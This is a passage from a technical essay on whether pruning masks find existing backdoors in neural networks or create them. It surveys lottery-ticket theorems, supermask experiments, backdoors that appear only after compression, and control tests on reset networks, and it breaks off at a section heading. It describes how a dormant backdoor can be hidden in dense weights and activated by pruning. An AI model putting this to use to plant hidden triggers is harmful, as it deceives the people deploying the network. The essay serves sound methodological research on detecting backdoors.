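| Depth of the random network | 2*l* | 2*l* |
| Conditions on the target network | no layer lengthens its input, and no weight exceeds 1/√(number of inputs) | no layer lengthens its input |
| Covers | one target network, fixed in advance | all target networks of that shape at once |

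For a target network with three layers of width 100, with *ε* and *δ* both 0.01, the first formula gives a width of about 9 × 10¹⁴ before constants. The second gives about 2,150 times *C*. Pensia and colleagues also proved that the width can't be much smaller than this second figure. A random network with *m* weights has at most 2^*m* subnetworks, and approximating every possible target network to within *ε* requires at least a certain number of them. For two-layer networks, the width must therefore be at least about *d* · log(1/*ε*).

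They tried the construction on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. For each of its 397,000 weights they drew about 21 random numbers and had a solver find the best subset. The resulting network had the same accuracy, but it needed 3.7 million random coefficients, and the solver took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

Later work removed most of the restrictions on the kind of network, extending the theorems to convolutional networks and to residual networks such as ResNet-20. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) addresses attention, the main component of language models. In *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) studied weights of limited precision, which is how computers store them. They found that the required width still grows only logarithmically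 and that the probability of failure shrinks exponentially.

### A backdoored network as the target network

The proofs of these theorems don't depend on what the target network does, so the target can be a backdoored classifier. Suppose a small network classifies photographs well and assigns every patched photograph to the attacker's class. A wide enough random network then contains a subnetwork whose class scores are all within *ε* of the small network's. The two networks agree on every image where the small network's top score exceeds the next by more than 2*ε*. If *ε* is small enough, the subnetwork has nearly the same clean accuracy and ASR as the small network.

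The condition that no layer lengthens its input is hardly a restriction, because any ReLU network without bias terms can be scaled down to meet it. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number multiplies every class score by that number, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. Scaling down also narrows the gaps between scores, so *ε* has to shrink with them, but under the theorem of Pensia and colleagues this adds little to the required width.

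The random network that contains this subnetwork was never trained on the patch, and before pruning it classifies at chance. A researcher who found the right mask could still measure a clean accuracy of 92% and an ASR of 99%. Because Pensia and colleagues' result covers all target networks of a given shape at once, the same random weights also contain a clean classifier, a classifier with a trigger in a different corner, and one with a different target class. The dense network can't be computing all of these. So finding a mask that yields a backdoor is no evidence that the dense network has one or, if it does, that it computes it in the kept weights.

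### Deleting one of two cancelling weights

In the toy network without C, the weights A and B cancelled exactly, and deleting B created a backdoor. The same can happen when two weights only nearly cancel. Suppose two hidden units each output 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. They connect to the target class with weights 3.0 and −2.9, and the correct class always scores 1.

| Output weights left in place | Target class on a triggered image | Rival class | Prediction |
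|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and −2.9 (dense network) | 0.1 | 1 | rival |
| 3.0 only | 3.0 | 1 | target |
| −2.9 only | −2.9 | 1 | rival |
| neither | 0 | 1 | rival |

The dense network ignores the trigger. Deleting the smaller output weight, −2.9, creates a backdoor that passes the usual checks, because on untriggered images both units output 0 and the rival class still wins. The remaining weights keep their original values, so no one can object that retraining changed them.

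Magnitude pruning makes this deletion only if its cutoff falls between 2.9 and 3.0, since a higher cutoff removes both weights. If the two magnitudes were swapped, it would delete the positive weight first and no backdoor would appear. A real network may contain many such pairs, though, so someone who tries dozens of sparsity levels and reports the one with the highest ASR is more likely to find a cutoff that separates one. A learned mask doesn't depend on this coincidence, because deleting −2.9 directly reduces the error the search minimises.

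Near-cancellation is common in a random network, where each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. In a trained network, it could arise if the owner tried to train a backdoor away and the training added a weight that suppresses the trigger detector without removing it. Pruning that weight would then reactivate the original backdoor.

### Width, randomness and the search for a mask

The corollary requires a network much wider than the one being imitated. The digit experiment used 21 random numbers per imitated weight. At that ratio, the 270,000 weights of ResNet-20 could imitate a network of about 13,000 weights. This is a rough estimate, because ResNet-20 is convolutional and uses each weight at many positions. But the theorems clearly do not guarantee that an untrained ResNet-20 contains a backdoored classifier as good as a trained ResNet-20.

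This limit matters less for the winning Trojan ticket, which classifies ordinary images at chance. To reproduce the ticket's behavior, a subnetwork only has to respond to a patch, and a patch detector is far smaller than a full classifier. The dense network may be too small to contain a second good classifier by chance but large enough to contain many accidental patch detectors.

The theorems also assume independent random weights. Pensia and colleagues showed that the weights need not be exactly uniform and can be normally distributed, but a trained network's weights depend on one another and on the data, so the corollary applies to backdoored networks only by analogy. Training might leave fewer spare combinations of weights than a random network has, or it might leave more, since it produces many units that respond to edges, colours and corners. *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network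 Pruning (2021)* instead analyses random and magnitude pruning of a given network and shows that, under mild assumptions, the pruned network can stay close to the original. The localization reading assumes this closeness, but with 0.05% of the weights remaining, the Trojan ticket is no longer close to the dense network on ordinary images.

Proving that a mask exists is also much easier than finding it. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork. Such an algorithm would also solve the general problem of training small networks, which is known to be hard. The solver of Pensia and colleagues succeeded because it was given trained weights to copy.

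A worst-case hardness result implies little about easy cases, however, and a fixed patch in a fixed corner is an easy case. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, note that the theory proves only that subnetworks that work without training exist, but that experiments suggest they can be found efficiently. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, regard existence as settled and the search as the remaining difficulty. In their test on a clothing-image task, the standard search method, edge-popup, lost 17 points of accuracy when deleting 95% of an untrained network's weights instead of 90%.

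The counting argument also assumes that someone chooses among the masks, but one-shot magnitude pruning produces only one mask at each sparsity level. In a random network, that mask does not depend on the trigger, so the relevant probability is close to *q*, the chance that one given subnetwork works, however large *S* is. Picking the best of 34 sparsity levels adds only about five bits of choice. The theorems are therefore a much more serious problem for learned masks than for one-shot magnitude pruning. Iterative magnitude pruning on poisoned data falls in between, because the magnitudes in each round depend on training that included the trigger.

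### How much a mask can specify

The number of possible masks limits how much a search can build. Keeping 135 of 270,000 weights allows about 2^1,670 masks, so choosing one specifies at most about 1,670 bits, or about 210 characters of plain text. Keeping half the weights allows about 270,000 bits.

Natale and colleagues show by counting that a network needs at least ½ · (1/(2*ε*))^(*d*²) different subnetworks to approximate every linear map with *d* inputs and *d* outputs to within *ε*. Choosing the right subnetwork therefore takes at least about log₂(1/(2*ε*)) bits for each weight in the target map, or about 5.6 bits for an error of 0.01.

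| Weights kept, out of 270,000 | Bits in the choice of mask | Most weights that masks can imitate, error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 135 (0.05%) | 1,670 | 300 |
| 2,700 (1%) | 21,800 | 3,900 |
| 27,000 (10%) | 126,600 | 22,400 |
| 135,000 (50%) | 270,000 | 47,800 |

The last column applies to a search that must be able to imitate any network of that size, and a backdoor is only one function. Even so, a backdoor with one patch and one target class appears to fit in the top row. A coloured patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 values, which take 600 bits to record at eight bits each. Naming one of ten target classes takes between three and four more. A detector with one weight per value, each accurate to 0.01, would need about 420 bits, and a cruder one that responds to a few high-contrast pixels would need fewer.

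The count allows for a patch detector, but the 2^1,670 masks may not include one that works. The filters in ResNet-20 see 3 by 3 pixels at a time and slide over the whole image, so a detector for a patch in one corner has to combine several filters and distinguish that corner from the rest of the image. The count is much stronger evidence against a search building a good ten-class classifier from 135 fixed weights than against one building a patch detector.

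The 1,670-bit limit is too low for the winning Trojan ticket, because the pruning loop also trained the values of the kept weights. At eight bits per value, the 135 weights add 1,080 bits, and any batch normalisation parameters that survived pruning add more. The limit applies fully only to methods that select weights without changing their values, such as learned masks.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) argue in *No Free Prune* that a mask chosen with the help of data is itself a set of parameters. Their effective parameter count is the number of kept weights plus the information the mask carries about the training data, which is capped by the number of possible masks. For the ticket, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives 135 plus at most 1,670, or up to about 1,800 effective parameters. They suspect that iterative magnitude pruning comes much closer to its cap than methods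 that prune before training, which they offer as a reason its sparse networks perform better. If so, the 135-weight ticket has the capacity of a considerably larger model, and some of that capacity came from the poisoned data.

Chen and colleagues claim that the sparse pattern encodes most of the backdoor. *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks (2021)* proves that a random network whose weights are all +1 or −1 can be pruned to imitate any target network, if the random network is somewhat wider and deeper than the target. The random signs are set independently of the task, so whatever the subnetwork computes comes from the choice of mask. A pattern of kept positions can therefore encode a whole function in principle. But if the pattern did encode the Trojan ticket's backdoor, this would favour the view that pruning created the backdoor, since the theorem shows that the right pattern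 can produce a behaviour from weights that never had it.

### What extreme sparsity costs

The theorem of Pensia and colleagues does not specify how many weights the subnetwork keeps, but Natale and colleagues showed that it usually keeps a fixed fraction of the random network's weights. Malach and colleagues get a subnetwork about as small as the target network, but they start from an enormous random network. Natale and colleagues connected these two cases by calculating how large the random network must be if the mask can keep only a fraction *γ* of the weights.

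Their central result concerns subsets of a fixed size. Choosing exactly *k* out of *n* random numbers gets within *ε* of a wanted value, with at least some constant probability, if

*n* ≥ *c* · log₂(*k*/*ε*) / *H*₂(*k*/*n*),

where *c* is a constant and *H*₂(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures how many bits each yes-or-no choice supplies when a share *p* of the answers is yes. At one half, *H*₂ is 1. At 0.05% it is 0.0062, so the same number of weights supplies about 160 times fewer bits of choice. In the example with six routes, the same effect makes the error rise from 0.01 to 0.10 when the mask can keep only one route.

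Applied to whole networks, their formula gives guarantees only for tickets far larger than the Trojan ticket, which has 135 weights. Suppose the target network is a single layer of 100 weights, the allowed error is 0.01 and the mask keeps 0.05% of the random network. Even if the unspecified constant in the formula is only 1, the random network needs about 24 million weights, nearly ninety times as many as ResNet-20, and the mask keeps about 12,000 of them. Yet the counting limit allows 135 kept weights to imitate a target of up to about 300. Natale and colleagues proved a lower bound that nearly matches their guarantee as networks grow, but at this small scale the constants and logarithmic factors leave a wide gap. The Trojan ticket falls in that gap, so the theorems neither guarantee nor rule out an accidental backdoor of its size.

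More recent theory has not closed this gap. *Quantization vs Pruning (2025)* showed that pruning can exactly reproduce a target network when both networks have weights of limited precision. The 2026 theorem by Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale covers both exact and approximate imitation, but its width formula has no term for the number of weights kept, so it gives no guarantee at a chosen sparsity. They also describe the target network as only a proof device, because it is unknown in practice and computationally hard to identify.

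Pruning whole units gives a search less freedom than pruning individual weights. In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) studied how many random hidden units are needed to imitate a single ReLU unit with *d* inputs to within an error *ε*. If pruning can delete individual weights, on the order of *d* · log(*d*/*ε*) units are enough. If it can only delete whole units, and the output weights are fixed at 1, some targets need at least on the order of *d*/*ε*. For 100 inputs and an error of 0.01, that is roughly 1,300 units against 10,000, ignoring constants, and the gap widens as the error shrinks.

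For this reason, a backdoor found by deleting whole units is somewhat less likely to be an artefact of the search than one found by deleting individual weights. But this advantage depends on how precise the imitation has to be, and a backdoor only has to push one score above another. In the example with weights 3.0 and −2.9, deleting the second hidden unit creates the same backdoor as deleting its output weight.

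## Experiments in which masks gave networks functions they lacked

The theorems guarantee a useful subnetwork only when the random network is much wider than the network it imitates. Experiments are needed to learn whether masks can also produce a useful subnetwork in networks of ordinary size. Since 2018, several groups have taken networks that could not do a task and made them able to do it by changing little except which weights were present.

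### Masks copied from a trained network

Zhou and colleagues found the first supermasks while studying why iterative magnitude pruning works. They used a fully connected network with 266,000 weights on MNIST and three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. An untrained network classifies about 10% of the MNIST digits correctly, and deleting weights at random does not change that. They trained the network, noted which weights ended up largest, and deleted all the others from the untrained version. This masked network classified nearly 40% of the digits correctly, even though the remaining weights still had their random starting values and training had determined only which ones to keep.

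They then compared ten rules for choosing the weights. The best rule kept weights that ended up large and had the same sign before and after training. Networks masked this way reached 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to as much as 86% and 41% when they also replaced each kept weight with a constant of the same sign, using one magnitude per layer. So the exact random values mattered little, and the masked network's accuracy depended mostly on the signs and on which weights were kept.

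Zhou and colleagues explain these results by their claim that masking is a form of training. Take three weights, and suppose the mask keeps a weight if its trained size is above 0.3:

| Starting value | Trained value | Large-weight mask leaves | Same-sign mask leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −0.15 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0 |

Deleting the first weight changes it from 0.10 to 0, almost exactly its trained value. The third weight changed sign during training, so deleting it brings it closer to its trained value of 0.60. Masking therefore brings the network closer to the trained one without training any weights.

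Researchers tested whether deleting weights helps because it moves them in the direction training would have taken them. If so, zero should be a good value only for weights that were shrinking. In a pruning loop that trained the kept weights, they set a pruned weight to zero if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise froze it at its starting value. The resulting networks matched ordinary pruning at low pruning rates and beat it at high ones. Zeroing the weights that had grown instead gave worse results than zeroing the same number at random.

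### Masks trained on a task

Zhou and colleagues also learned masks directly. They sampled the masks from adjustable probabilities, much as Csordás and colleagues later did, but applied them to frozen random weights. In some runs they multiplied each layer's kept weights by a common factor to make up for the deleted ones.

| Network and data | Best mask copied from training | Learned mask, random weights | Best learned mask, with constants or rescaling | Ordinary training |
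|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Each mask figure is the best across all sparsity levels tested, which slightly inflates the masks' results. But the gap between 24% and 65% is much too large for this to explain. It suggests that optimizing a mask for the task can encode far more in it than choosing it by a rule based only on trained weights.

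Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that random sampling was holding this method back, because in a large network the search almost never sees the same subnetwork twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, has no sampling:

1. Give every weight a random positive score, and never change the weight itself.
2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 30%, and run a batch of images through the network.
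3. Work out, for each unit, whether a higher or lower input would have reduced the error.
4. Raise the score of every weight that would have pushed its unit in the helpful direction, and lower the others. Deleted weights get new scores too.
5. Choose the top-scoring weights again and repeat.

Suppose that raising the input to a unit by 1 would cut the error by 0.5. Two of the weights feeding this unit come from units with an output of 1. One is a deleted weight of 0.4 with a score of 0.49, and the other is a kept weight of −0.3 with a score of 0.51. With a step size of 0.1, the first score rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02 to 0.51, and the second falls by 0.015 to 0.495. The first weight is now kept and the second deleted, which raises the unit's input by 0.7. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap reduces the error on that batch, provided the error changes smoothly enough.

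On CIFAR-10, the gap between the masked random networks and trained dense ones shrank as the networks became deeper and wider. A wide enough network with six convolutional layers, keeping half of its random weights, did as well as the same network after ordinary training. Widening helped even with the number of kept weights held constant, so the gain came partly from having more weights to choose among.

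The ImageNet results are harder to attribute to the task being small, because ImageNet has a thousand classes and random guessing is right only 0.1% of the time. A Wide ResNet-50 whose random weights differed only in sign within each layer reached 73.3% accuracy when a mask kept 30% of them, matching a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size as the subnetwork. Normally distributed random weights gave 67.95%, and training the full Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

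A network can gain a function without having any connections deleted. In *Slot Machines* (2021), Aladago and Torresani gave each connection a few fixed random values and let a search choose one of them, so every connection stayed active. With two values per connection, a network with six convolutional layers reached 85.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A mask similarly selects either a weight's value or zero, and in both cases the selection fits the network to the data.

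### Many functions from one set of weights

In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) learned a separate mask for every task on one random network. This makes it difficult to argue that a random network with a good supermask for a task was predisposed to that task.

"Supermasks in Superposition" split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each. A single random ResNet-50 with 100 masks averaged up to 89.58% accuracy, against 92.55% for separately trained networks. The paper also created 2,500 tasks from MNIST, each with its own fixed scrambling of the pixels, and learned a mask for each on a network of about 315,000 weights. After 250 such tasks, a network that also had to identify which task an image belonged to reached 94.91% accuracy.

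The dense network does none of the 2,500 tasks, so the localization claim would be false for every one of these masks, as expected from the theorems. The supposed locations would also overlap, because without overlap each mask could average only 126 weights, far fewer than a supermask for digits has in any of these experiments.

A trained network is a closer match for the backdoor case because its weights are not random. Wortsman and colleagues describe *Piggyback*, a 2018 method by Arun Mallya, Dillon Davis and Svetlana Lazebnik, as learning a binary mask for each new task on a network already trained on ImageNet. The mask can reuse detectors for edges, colours and shapes that ImageNet training produced, so it has more useful weights to select from than it would in a random network. But the network was not trained for the new tasks, and the mask combines the detectors to perform them.

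### A mask optimised on the trigger

If edge-popup were used to find a mask for the backdoor task, it would raise the score of every weight that pushes triggered images towards the target class. The update would be the same whether the dense network uses the weight for that purpose or another weight normally cancels it, so the search would not favour a backdoor that already existed.

Testing a mask on new images is the usual protection against overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the mask found a function or created it. The accuracies above were all measured on test images that the search never used, so a learned mask can produce a function that works well on new data even though the dense network never had it. A high ASR on fresh triggered images could therefore still come from a backdoor that the mask created.

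A mask can also reach a high ASR without detecting the trigger. The final layer of ResNet-20 has 640 weights, 64 for each class. If a mask deletes the 576 that feed the other nine classes and keeps only positive weights for the target class, the network predicts the target class for nearly every image, patched or not. A search that rewards only ASR can return this mask. Also rewarding correct answers on unpatched images rules it out, but the supermask results suggest that a search could satisfy both criteria in a network with enough weights to choose from.

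How far this worry extends depends on how many weights the mask keeps:

| Source of the subnetwork | Share of weights kept | What the method could change |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks of Zhou and colleagues | 11% to 93% | which weights stay |
| Edge-popup, Ramanujan and colleagues | 10% to 90%, best at 30% to 70% | which weights stay |
| Signed supermasks | 0.5% to 4% | which weights stay, and their signs |
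| Trojan ticket of Chen and colleagues | about 0.05% | which weights stay, and their values through retraining |

*Signing the Supermask* (Koster, Grothe and Rettinger, 2022) uses signed supermasks, which can delete a random weight, keep it or flip its sign. On MNIST, the method kept an average of 3.77% of a fully connected network's weights, about 10,000, and reached 97.48% accuracy, compared with 97.42% for the same network after ordinary training. Across 50 runs with different random weights, the share kept barely varied. Flipping a weight's sign is a bigger intervention than deleting it, so these results overstate what a mask that only deletes weights can do at the same density.

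Koster and colleagues found that one of their masks had deleted every first-layer weight from the pixels that are background in MNIST images and kept weights from the pixels where digits appear. The random weights contained no information about where digits appear, so the search for the mask added it. Similarly, a mask optimised on images with a patch in one corner could keep the weights from that corner's pixels.

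At densities of 10% or more, a learned mask that produces a backdoor is very weak evidence that the dense network had one. If a search can find a mask that makes a network with random weights sort photographs into ten classes, it should easily find one that makes a network respond to a fixed patch, which is a much simpler pattern. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested a patch.

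The same inference is much less secure when only 0.05% of the weights are kept. Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards both ends of the range they tried, and Christopherson and colleagues found that it dropped sharply between 10% and 5% of the weights kept. The sparsest signed supermasks kept ten times the share that the Trojan ticket did, and the MNIST one had about 75 times as many weights. However, the counting limit still leaves room for a patch detector, which favours construction.

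Edge-popup keeps the same fraction of weights in every layer. In ResNet-20 at 0.05% density, the published code would keep one of 432 weights in the first layer and one of 640 in the last. A failure under that rule would reveal little, because the search would have had almost no choice in those two layers. Wortsman and colleagues gave each layer its own budget in their ImageNet experiments, and a fair test on a sparse backdoor would need something similar.

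The size of the dense network matters as well as the number of weights kept. Choosing 135 weights out of 27 million supplies about 2,570 bits, compared with 1,670 for choosing the same number from ResNet-20. A larger network also contains more detectors to choose from. A tiny learned mask is therefore somewhat less convincing evidence of an existing circuit when it comes from a very large model, even though it keeps a smaller fraction of the weights.

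### Pruning by size

Magnitude pruning doesn't optimize for the trigger, so it can give a network a backdoor it lacked only if retraining teaches the backdoor to the remaining weights or the dense weights already contain the necessary information in some form.

One-shot pruning without retraining uses only the information in the weights. If the training data never contained the trigger, the weights hold no information about it, so the pruned network could respond to it only by accident. The supermask results are therefore weak evidence that one-shot magnitude pruning would create a backdoor in a clean network.

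Pruning results are harder to interpret when the network is backdoored. The poisoned images influenced its weights, so a sparse subnetwork that responds to the trigger is good evidence that the poisoning left traces in the large weights. But the dense network may produce its backdoor through a different circuit, leaving the one in the subnetwork dormant.

The pruning loop that Chen and colleagues used adds the other source, because it retrains on poisoned images in every round. Resetting the weights to early values between rounds discards most of what they learned in the previous round, but the mask can still carry something about the patch into the next one. The first result of Zhou and colleagues shows that a mask can have this kind of effect. Their large-weight mask raised accuracy on digits from 10% to nearly 40% after the weights were completely reset to their starting values.

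This is better support than Chen and colleagues gave for their claim that the Trojan ticket's sparse pattern encodes its backdoor. But Zhou and colleagues worked with hundreds of thousands of weights, and their copied masks lost most of their effect on the harder dataset. With only 135 weights left, the retrained values probably matter more than the positions.

### Backdoors that appear only after compression

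People often prune networks, or store their weights with less precision, so that they run on small devices. Security researchers have examined whether this can introduce a backdoor, and have found pruned networks with a behaviour the dense versions lacked.

In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), Tian, Suya and colleagues studied three network designs on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs. The full networks classified between 91.3% and 98.4% of triggered images correctly on average, so they had no working backdoor. After an automatic tool pruned them by size at a rate of 0.3, they sent between 89.5% and 99.4% of triggered images to the target class. Clean accuracy fell by about four points at most. The pruning used no information about the trigger and was not followed by retraining.

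However, the researchers had already altered the weights by training the full networks to behave this way once pruned. The dense weights therefore contained the information about the trigger before pruning, in a form that did not affect the dense network's answers. This is an example of the dormant reading, and it refutes the argument that a backdoor found by size-based pruning must have been active in the full network because the pruning ignored the trigger.

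Tian and colleagues set out to create a dormant backdoor, so their result doesn't show that ordinary poisoning produces one. The dense networks of Chen and colleagues had a working backdoor before pruning. The densities also differ greatly, since a pruning rate of 0.3 leaves most of the network in place. Still, the networks that Tian and colleagues prepared for a rate of 0.3 often lost much of the backdoor at other rates, and the Trojan ticket's attack success rate also peaks at one sparsity level. This close dependence on the amount pruned is a reason to check whether a backdoor was active before pruning.

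*RIBAC* (Phan, Shi and colleagues, 2022) started with clean networks. Its compression procedure chose the mask, adjusted the weights and learned the trigger, so the procedure created the backdoor. With one thirty-second of the weights kept (about 3%), a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 91.77%, down from 94.61% before compression. Because the weights changed too, the main result doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

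Phan and colleagues also pruned networks that already had a backdoor, using a method that did not optimise for the trigger. On CIFAR-10, with one thirty-second of the weights left, clean accuracy was 39.14% and the ASR 38.93%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, both fell to 0.5%, which is chance. The comparison appears to use a backdoor that sends each class to a different target, so the network has to recognise the image to produce the target class. That may be why the backdoor did not outlast clean accuracy, whereas it did in the Trojan tickets, which use one target class for every image.

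In one intermediate run, they froze a clean, trained network's weights at their original values and trained only the mask and the trigger, which comes close to testing masks alone. They report a very high ASR with slightly lower clean accuracy. So a backdoor can appear in a clean network with no change to any kept weight, which is consistent with the construction reading.

We can't attribute the whole effect to the mask, because the trigger was learned too. Phan and colleagues limited the trigger to changing each pixel by at most 4 out of 255, but even faint patterns can push an ordinary network towards a chosen class if they are optimised for that network. Some of the effect might therefore have appeared without pruning. Testing the learned trigger on the unmasked network would show how much, and fixing the trigger beforehand while learning only the mask would isolate the mask's contribution.

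## Searches run on networks that lack the behaviour

Masks can give a network functions it did not have, so a mask that makes a pruned network show the backdoor behaviour when triggered does not by itself show that the search found an existing circuit. The obvious check is to run the same search, with the same settings, on a network known to lack the behaviour. If the search succeeds only on the backdoored network, something in that network made the difference. If it succeeds on both, its success on the backdoored network is little evidence that the circuit existed before pruning.

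Finding a subnetwork with a high ASR is weak evidence that the kept weights carry the dense network's backdoor if the search would often find one anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that the kept weights carry the backdoor, and that the search would return a high-ASR subnetwork 95% of the time if they do. If it would also return one 90% of the time when they don't, a success raises the researcher's estimate only from 50% to 51%. If it would return one only 5% of the time when they don't, the same success raises the estimate to 95%. Running the search on networks with no backdoor gives an imperfect estimate of how often it succeeds when the kept weights don't carry the backdoor, because those networks may behave differently from ones that have a backdoor elsewhere in their weights.

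### BERT with its weights randomised

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) studied what BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, learns about grammar during training. They trained a small output layer, called a classification head, on a language task while learning a mask over the model's twelve layers, whose weights stayed fixed. Each mask entry covered a whole neuron, so a zero removed all of that neuron's weights.

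There were three tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In dependency parsing, it finds the word that each word attaches to, as a subject attaches to its verb. In named entity recognition, it picks out the names of people, places and organisations.

Cao and colleagues then ran the same search on two reset networks, which are control networks whose weights have been randomised or shuffled to remove the behaviour. One had random weights in its twelve encoder layers but kept BERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. The other had random embeddings as well.

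| Task | Mask on pretrained BERT | Mask, encoder reset | Mask, everything reset | Ordinary training, everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 | 74.48 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 | 84.42 |
| Named entity recognition | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 | 70.08 |

The parsing score falls by 33 points when the encoder is random and by 47 when all the weights are, so most of what the mask achieved on pretrained BERT depended on the pretrained weights. The tagging score falls by only 6 points when the encoder is random, so the 93.39 score alone does not show that the mask found a tagging circuit in BERT's layers.

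Part-of-speech tagging needs less context than parsing. Cao and colleagues point out that the network with a reset encoder still has information about individual words in its embeddings, and a word's part of speech depends mostly on which word it is. "The", for example, is nearly always a determiner. Parsing depends on how the words in a sentence relate to one another, which the embeddings don't contain. Even the fully reset network reaches 71.53 on tagging, probably because random embeddings still give each word its own list of numbers, from which the head can learn the usual tag of each common word.

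A backdoor with a fixed patch is more like tagging than parsing, so a search for one is likely to reach a high attack success rate (ASR) even in a network without a backdoor. A high ASR in the backdoored network would mean little without a measurement of that baseline.

The mask in this study was less flexible than the masks that Ramanujan and colleagues learned on random image networks. BERT has 72 large weight matrices with 768 neurons each, so a mask over neurons has about 55,000 entries for a model with 110 million weights. This may be why the mask scored only 39.84 on parsing in the fully reset network, while ordinary training reached 74.48. Cao and colleagues also tried a coarser mask, with one entry for each of the 72 matrices, and it still did well on parsing and tagging in pretrained BERT. Seventy-two yes-or-no choices are too few to specify a parser, so in that case the ability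 must have come from BERT's weights and the trained head.

The score on a reset network reflects both what the mask assembled and what the head learned, which makes it harder to interpret. A backdoor search on an image classifier would normally avoid this problem by keeping the existing output layer.

The comparison can also break down at extreme sparsity. Cao and colleagues repeated the searches with stronger penalties for keeping weights. At the strongest penalty, the mask scored higher with the encoder reset than with pretrained BERT, both on tagging (86.10 against 84.86) and on named entities (57.56 against 50.67). They attribute this to the penalty forcing too much sparsity. A control for the winning Trojan ticket therefore has to run at the ticket's own sparsity, not with 10% of the weights kept.

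### Where the masks fell

Cao and colleagues also counted the weights the masks kept in each layer. In the network with a reset encoder, the kept weights were spread evenly across layers. In pretrained BERT they were concentrated in particular layers, which were lowest for tagging, higher for parsing and highest for named entities. Ian Tenney and co-authors had found the same order in 2019 by training classifiers on each layer's output.

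The concentration in certain layers of pretrained BERT is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the score. All the layers of a randomly weighted BERT are alike, so a search that assembles a function from scratch has no basis for favouring any one of them. The concentration therefore means that the search was responding to differences between layers that training had produced. However, this evidence only identifies layers, and the localization claim for backdoors concerns individual weights.

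The same check would need adjusting for an image classifier. The layers of ResNet-20 differ in size, and later ones combine information from a larger area of the image, so a search that constructed a patch detector might favour certain layers even in a network that had never seen the patch. Because chance would no longer predict an even spread, the check should compare the masks' positions in a poisoned network with those in a clean one.

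### Shuffled networks and circuits that don't exist

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used reset networks to test the search methods themselves. They worked with small language models and treated a circuit as a set of connections between components, mainly attention heads, which move information from one word position to another. They compared three methods:

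- Their own method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works back from the output. It switches off one connection at a time and leaves it off if the output barely changes.
- Subnetwork Probing is the mask-learning method of Cao and colleagues without the trained head.
- HISP estimates the importance of each component from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

To make a reset network, they shuffled each layer's query, key and value matrices (the weights that determine what an attention head looks for and passes on) along the head dimension, and shuffled the bias terms of the other components. Shuffling destroys the behaviour but preserves features such as the average size of the activity in each layer. A network with fresh random weights might also differ in those features, so a search could fail on it for reasons unrelated to the missing behaviour.

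Each method then had to find a part of the shuffled network that imitated the original network's output. Conmy and colleagues measured imitation by the KL divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities to every possible next word and grows as the probabilities move apart. Since the shuffled network does not have the behaviour, no circuit in it could explain the behaviour. They reason that a method that finds one anyway will probably also add spurious components when run on an ordinary trained network.

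Conmy and colleagues ran the test on a two-layer model with 305 connections. The task was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley". All three methods came much closer to the original's output on the trained network than on the shuffled one, so all of them were detecting something real. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing could also fit the shuffled network when they replaced the switched-off components with zeros. Subnetwork Probing could do so to some extent even when it replaced them with activity from a different input. They conclude that these methods are "somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist".

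The weakest combination in this test, a learned mask with deletion to zero, is also the usual way to look for a backdoor subnetwork. The masks here covered whole components, whereas a backdoor mask covers single weights. A mask over single weights can be set in more ways, so it would probably be more prone to the problem.

Conmy and colleagues were unsure why zeros made the search more successful on both trained and shuffled networks. They suggested that zeros may be more disruptive to "negative" components, which work against the task. If so, some of the improvement came from removing parts that suppressed the behaviour, as in the toy network where deleting weight B let weight A trigger the backdoor.

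They also found that when a search maximised a task score instead of imitating the original network, the resulting circuit could do the task better than the whole model. In one task, the model has to choose the right name from a sentence, and the score measures how strongly it prefers that name to the wrong one. The full model scored about 4, and some circuits scored more than 15. A mask optimised for ASR has the same flaw, because its objective doesn't penalise a subnetwork for responding to the trigger more strongly than the dense network does. A stricter objective would require the mask to reproduce the dense network's outputs on patched and unpatched images.

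### A control that the deletion test passed

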